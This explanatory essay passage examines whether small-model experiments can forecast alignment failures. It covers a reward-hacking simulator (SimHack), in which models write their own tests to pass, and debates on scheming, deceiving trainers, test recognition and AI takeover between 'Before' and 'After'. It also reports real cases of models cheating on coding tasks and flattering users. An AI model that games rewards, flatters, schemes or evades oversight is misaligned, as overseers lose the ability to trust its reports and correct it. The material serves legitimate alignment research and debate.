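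The size at which the conflict ended varied about 60-fold across model families, from 0.12B for Meta's OPT to 7B for Falcon. It was 1.3B for Cerebras's models, 1.7B for BLOOM and 3.5B for Pythia. Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen3 models showed no conflict at any size tested. Each family has its own γ and δ in the formula. A sweep of Falcon models would have been a very poor guide to OPT.

The evidence for this pattern has weaknesses. The paper has one author and does not isolate what causes the differences between families. Amin credits better data with removing the conflict between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but concedes that other parts of the recipe also changed. Thresholds are also imprecise for families with only a few models. Even for Pythia, the best-measured family, the 95% interval runs from 2.9B to 13.4B, and elsewhere the paper treats the 1B model as the transition point.

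Amin also argues that narrow models cause the conflict. A model's width is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. When Amin divided both scores by width, the conflict disappeared in all five families tested. But the division can produce this result by itself. Suppose that doubling a model's width raises its reasoning score from 40 to 60 and lowers its truthfulness score from 30 to 25. If the smaller model's width counts as 1, dividing by width makes reasoning fall from 40 to 30 and truthfulness fall from 30 to 12.5, so the two scores appear to move together. Amin acknowledges that the division could create a false correlation and offers a separate measurement inside the models as support.

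The title also overstates what the data show. A model that chooses a popular misconception on a multiple-choice test may simply have learned it, so the scores measure accuracy, not lying.

### Predicting recipes held out of the fit

In the remaining design, researchers fit a forecasting model on some recipes, predict the results of others and compare the predictions with real runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used this design to predict the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers are hacks.

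The experiment included 325 reinforcement learning runs under 33 recipes, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The runs trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on programming problems. In most runs, the model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by hacking, which meant writing its own test function that its code would pass. The starting rate of hacking did not determine its onset. Some models that began with more hacking took longer to reach onset, which also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

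The simulator, SimHack, ignores the billions of parameters in the network. For each training problem, it keeps track of the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else. It simulates one training step as follows:

1. It takes the problems that the recipe schedules for that step and draws a batch of answers at random, using the current probabilities.
2. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same problem, as GRPO does, so a successful hack carries more weight when most other answers have failed.
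3. It adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch. One part of the adjustment strengthens or weakens the change that has built up since training began, and another part adds a new push towards or away from correct answers and hacks.
4. It smooths the adjustment over several steps and scales it by the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update.

Deng and colleagues fit numbers for how strongly each problem influences the others and how strongly it responds to them, so the adjustment also affects other problems. Learning to hack one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on the rest.

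They fitted these numbers on ten runs of the 0.6B model under one recipe. They then predicted the onset for the 4B model under eight recipes, which differed in the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate. Each SimHack prediction required the 4B model's answers from before reinforcement learning, but no data from its training. They ran 100 simulations for each recipe and compared them with ten real runs.

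SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between its ordering of the eight recipes by onset and the real ordering was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. For comparison, the researchers used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of the other five, which gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. Real runs did worse because onset varies so much between runs that five give only a rough estimate of the median.

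Both methods had an error of exactly zero on the recipe with the lowest learning rate, one of the eight, probably because hacking never took over in any of its runs. The researchers count the last step as the onset in such cases. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

SimHack also takes little compute. The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours in total, and a single real run of the 4B model used about 49. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orders for the training problems. In real runs with these orders, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it.

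These results show that a small model can predict reward hacking in a model seven times larger when the rest of the training is similar. The experiment did not test a new mechanism, because all eight target recipes used the same pool of problems, loophole and reinforcement learning algorithm as the runs that SimHack had learned from. One differed from the original recipe only in model size. When the researchers tried a different loophole, in which the model could hard-code the answers to visible examples, they refitted the simulator on runs with that loophole. They also say that other algorithms would need a different update rule.

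SimHack can't predict a new kind of behaviour either, since it only moves probability between its three categories. If longer reasoning let a model find a hack that the detector didn't recognize, the simulator would have no category for it.

### Mechanisms that no design can include

None of these designs can include a recipe the researchers don't have, whether a company is keeping it secret or nobody has invented it yet. The formula still has a γ and a δ for such a recipe, but the researchers have no data for estimating them.

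Researchers could assume that the next mechanism will differ from known ones about as much as those differ from one another. In the invented laboratory, the hacking rates at 10B were 1%, 13% and 7%, which have a standard deviation of 6 points. But three recipes are too few to estimate precisely how much recipes vary. If recipe effects follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 3 to 38 points. Ten recipes with the same spread would narrow it to between 4 and 11 points, while extra seeds would barely help.

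Even with ten recipes, the estimate applies only to new recipes that resemble the old ones. The models in all the alignment experiments above began by learning to predict human text, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to skip that stage.

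## Can the objection be tested?

No experiment can include a mechanism that nobody has invented, so critics ask whether any result could count against the objection. Their complaint is mostly about the larger theory behind the objection, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint at length. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they wrote the essay to answer critics who say that its work will destroy the world. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett who catalogued pre-training methods.)

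They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory with testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers could make capable ones behave in a friendly way, yet have always said afterwards that the new evidence fitted their theory.

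Barnett and colleagues compare a friendly AI to a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know a great deal about why people share food but have no similar record for AI systems that could take over if they tried.

A commenter on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied that many arguments about AI risk are logical, and that the behaviour they concern may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter argued that if people can already describe how an AI might deceive its trainers, they have reason to worry that a superhuman AI would do it. That is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't show how likely the deception is.

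Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of "alien drives" predicts behaviour seen in current models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also cheat and flatter, so these cases fit human drives better.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite these cases as support for their theory, so they also have to accept that honest models would have been evidence against it. An observation can raise confidence in a theory only if its absence would have lowered it. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, thinks it 80% likely that models will cheat, and would raise the 50% to 55% if they did. If the models didn't cheat, that person would have to drop to 30%, because 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%.

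### What would change a pessimist's mind

Soares anticipated the charge in 2022. He wrote that if language models learned to answer moral questions as well as other questions, he would not treat this as much evidence either way about the difficulty of alignment. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, he wrote, but this doesn't make a cleverer chimp more likely than a cleverer squirrel to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes.

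He also said that a technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model, as might seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. Full superintelligence without a turn would convince him, but too late to matter. He conceded that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late, because people had already seen most of the advance evidence he expected.

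Soares named in advance what he would discount, which made it harder to accuse him of inventing excuses later. His thresholds are less useful, since he says only that he hopes to know them when he sees them. A mathematician working with Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and a reader of the 2022 post can't tell whether that met one of his thresholds.

In the discussion under *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change the pessimists' expectations. One commenter wanted models to almost never fail on safety-related tasks within their abilities, which would include not lying in a chain of thought or deleting a codebase. Alternatively, the commenter suggested a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a 2019 language model. Success would make the commenter more hopeful but probably wouldn't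 change their overall view.

Other people in the discussion distrusted the near-zero standard. One warned that a falling failure rate can look like progress when it isn't. Another, who had worked with Barak on a study of scheming, predicted that observed misbehaviour would fall to zero by default, partly because models will get better at recognizing tests. A rate of zero, which one pessimist would take as good news, would therefore be almost no evidence to another.

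Barak made a similar charge against anyone who expects an unknown breakthrough to build on current capabilities and also make current alignment methods useless. He wrote that such a person is saying no evidence can change their mind. The commenter he was answering disagreed and pointed to existing evidence against today's methods. For example, people reward answers they like over true ones, and a model's chain of thought becomes harder to read the less its training depends on human text. Researchers can check both claims in current models, so this commenter's pessimism was at least partly testable.

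### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the decisive test can't come in time. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on their book's website, they call "Before" the period in which AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. "After" begins when an AI could kill everyone if it preferred to. In the After period, researchers have to rely on methods they could test only Before.

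Their example is a coworker, Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. Making him mock dictator of your town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, whereas a real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament. Similarly, an AI in a laboratory doesn't correctly see itself as able to take over.

Researchers could try to trick a weaker AI into thinking it has a way to attack or escape. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for a fake opportunity is different from one that builds a real weapon or escape route and understands it in detail. A good theory of how the AI thinks might let researchers predict the second case from the first, but that theory would also be untested on an AI with a real opportunity.

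In another thought experiment, aliens offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and will destroy it if the delivery fails. The offer comes before anyone has discovered Newton's laws, which work very well at ordinary speeds but fail near the speed of light. Scientists then discover the laws and argue, with many successful predictions to support them, that Earth can now make the delivery. The only signs that the laws might fail are small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and a regulator would have to forbid the delivery on that basis.

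The story of Newton's theory shows that long success under one set of conditions may not carry over to another. It also gives some support to testing, because astronomers could safely measure the theory's flaws from Earth. Alignment researchers who change a mechanism in small models are looking for the same sort of anomaly.

Barnett and colleagues reject the sharp line between Before and After. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off like a simple tool but not nearly powerful enough to take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a long middle range too, in which the AIs can resist control in some circumstances and people can still find and fix problems. Similarly, if people used genetic engineering to make each generation smarter, there would be many intermediate stages before the enhanced humans could defeat everyone else.

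Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that slow progress wouldn't help. If you enslaved baby dragons, they wrote, it wouldn't matter how quickly they grew up, because the adults would roast you. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. They think language models are better evidence, because OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and patching the problems it found.

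Barak extends the Bob example to many generations of Bobs, which developers will deploy first as interns, then as managers and perhaps eventually as mayors. He thinks researchers will never have to generalize from jailbreaks straight to takeover, only from the problems they have already faced to the next one.

A series of small steps is easier to study than one leap, but it can still end badly. One commenter called this a repeated game that people can lose only once. If ten successive systems were each powerful enough to take over, and alignment methods had a 95% chance of carrying over to each one, the chance of their carrying over to all ten would be about 60%.

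Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with Barak in the same discussion that progress will be fairly continuous, but he expects it to be fast. He doesn't expect any AI to scheme against its company, take over the data centre and then get caught. If this happened repeatedly before an AI could succeed, he would conclude that people had several chances to learn. Other people can check this prediction. Such an incident would support Barak's view that failures give warning, but the absence of one would be weak evidence, because it could result from either good alignment or well-hidden scheming.

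### Four claims that could fail separately

The objection to model-size sweeps is narrower than the book's theory and is easier to test if we split it into separate claims.

| Claim | What would count against it | Can researchers check it? |
|---|---|---|
| New mechanisms cause jumps in capability | The old trend still forecasts well after a new mechanism arrives | Yes, whenever one arrives |
| Alignment properties shift when the mechanism changes | Models of the same size with different mechanisms behave alike, across several properties | Yes, where comparable models exist |
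| Small models give no warning of the shift | A shift measured in small models predicts the shift in large ones | Yes, once the mechanism exists |
| The shift is worst past a dangerous threshold | Systems past the threshold behave as tests on weaker ones predicted | Not safely |

Reasoning models already give some support to the claim about capability. DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero support the claim that properties shift, although Llama 3.1 8B went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without starting to hack. If the claim about small models means that they never give warning, it is false, because SimHack used runs of a 0.6B model to predict when a 4B model would start hacking. It is still unclear whether small models usually give warning.

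The claim about a dangerous threshold is harder to test because the only direct test is to build a system that could take over and see what it does. Researchers can test systems close to the threshold, but if an AI behaves well only while it can't win, those tests will miss the problem. If defenders of the objection answered every reassuring experiment with this claim, critics could fairly call the objection unfalsifiable.

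### A Bayesian example

An invented example shows how much a test could tell us. Suppose that the objection gives each change of mechanism a 50% chance of breaking a property, and a rival view gives it 10%. A "break" might mean that the rate of reward hacking at least triples. After each change, researchers update the odds on the objection against its rival:

new odds = old odds × P(result | objection) / P(result | rival)

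Starting from even odds, and treating the changes as independent, they would get these results:

| Result | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| One survival | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 36% |
| Three survivals | (0.5/0.9)³ = 0.17 | 15% |
| One break | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 83% |
| One break and three survivals | 0.86 | 46% |

A single break counts for slightly less than three survivals, so on these numbers the objection makes real predictions and can lose.

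Suppose the objection predicts extra breaks only past a dangerous threshold and makes the same predictions as its rival below it. A survival then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, and a break multiplies them by 0.1/0.1 = 1. No result from today's systems would change the odds, whether it was R1-Zero's cheating or a reassuring result.

The same arithmetic applies to a comparison from the book that Barak criticizes in *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*. People climb a ladder in the dark, and each rung brings a reward, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone. Barak says experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a world like this. But every rung below the top is safe in the ladder story too, so safe rungs alone aren't evidence against it. Evidence against it would have to be something else, such as harmful failures that grow gradually on the way up.

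If the chance of a break below the threshold were 15% under an intermediate version of the objection and still 10% under the rival, each survival would multiply the odds on the objection by 0.94. Ten survivals would lower the odds about as much as one survival does in the table.

Even the 50% version would take a long time to test. To reach odds of 20 to 1 for the correct view, researchers would need about six changes of mechanism on average if the objection is right and about eight if the rival view is. Training on human feedback and long reasoning arrived about two years apart, and at that pace six changes would take more than a decade. Researchers could measure several properties at each change, but the results would be correlated, so they would count for less than results from separate changes.

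### Predictions made before reasoning models

If researchers count breaks after the fact, they can argue about what counts as a break. Forecasters can avoid much of that argument by publishing predictions before a mechanism arrives. SimHack's developers tested their simulator on recipes they had left out of its fit, and registered predictions apply the same idea to recipes that don't exist yet.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made one such pair of predictions, about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. If we take Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%, a gold medal would double the odds of his view relative to Christiano's, which is one bit of evidence. If no AI won, the evidence for Christiano's view would be only about an eighth of a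 bit, because 0.92/0.84 is about 1.10. Christiano also said that a win might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very sudden transition to superhuman AI, from 30% to 50%.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that their models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Christiano later confirmed that the prediction had come true. He and Yudkowsky had made their forecasts years before the first reasoning models, and OpenAI described its model as a general reasoning model.

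The result is still weak evidence for or against the objection. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano had already thought that a lucky year of easy problems could produce a gold medal. He also wrote that the bet wasn't much of a test of extrapolating trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. When the result came in, one commenter had lost track of which views of AI had produced the disagreement, which is a good reason to write down the theory behind a forecast along with the number.

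Christiano also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could stake a surprising prediction. Neither found a clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky offered outcomes he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but admitted it was hard to pay out before the end was close.

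Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a larger set of forecasts from the same period. In the tournament, 169 people made predictions between June and October 2022, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Some participants were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored much higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. The scores don't show whether the forecasts were too low because of new mechanisms, larger models or better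 data.

Both records are about capability. A 2022 forecast of the cheating rate of a model trained by reinforcement learning would have tested the objection far more directly, but nobody seems to have published one.

### A fair test of the next mechanism

Forecasters could do better with the next mechanism. Suppose the invented laboratory from earlier sections is about to adopt one. It asks people with different views to predict the reward hacking rate of its first large model with that mechanism. They divide their probability among three ranges:

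| Basis of the forecast | Below 2% | 2% to 10% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old sweep, taken at face value | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Weak form of the objection | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Strong form of the objection | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A rate of 1% would favor the old sweep over the weak form of the objection by a factor of 1.8 and over the strong form by 2.7. A rate of 13% would favor the weak form over the sweep by a factor of 10, and the strong form over the sweep by about 17. It would therefore take several results like the first to offset one like the second.

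Each rival theory should have its own row. Barak expects tendencies to change gradually from one generation to the next, so he might put most of his probability near the last generation's rate. Byrnes expects more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to make motives worse. To include his theory in this test, he would have to say how much worse.

The forecasters would also have to agree on several details in advance:

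- the tasks and the definition of reward hacking
- the size of the model
- what counts as a new mechanism
- whether to measure the model before or after safety training, which could hide the effect

The laboratory should promise to publish the result, whatever it is. Its employees can register forecasts before the first small run, but outsiders can do so only before they hear about the method.

Continual learning is a good test case because developers are already working on it. Forecasters could record predictions now of how often a system that updates its own weights will hack its reward, both at release and after six months of use. A sweep of newly trained models can inform only the prediction for release.
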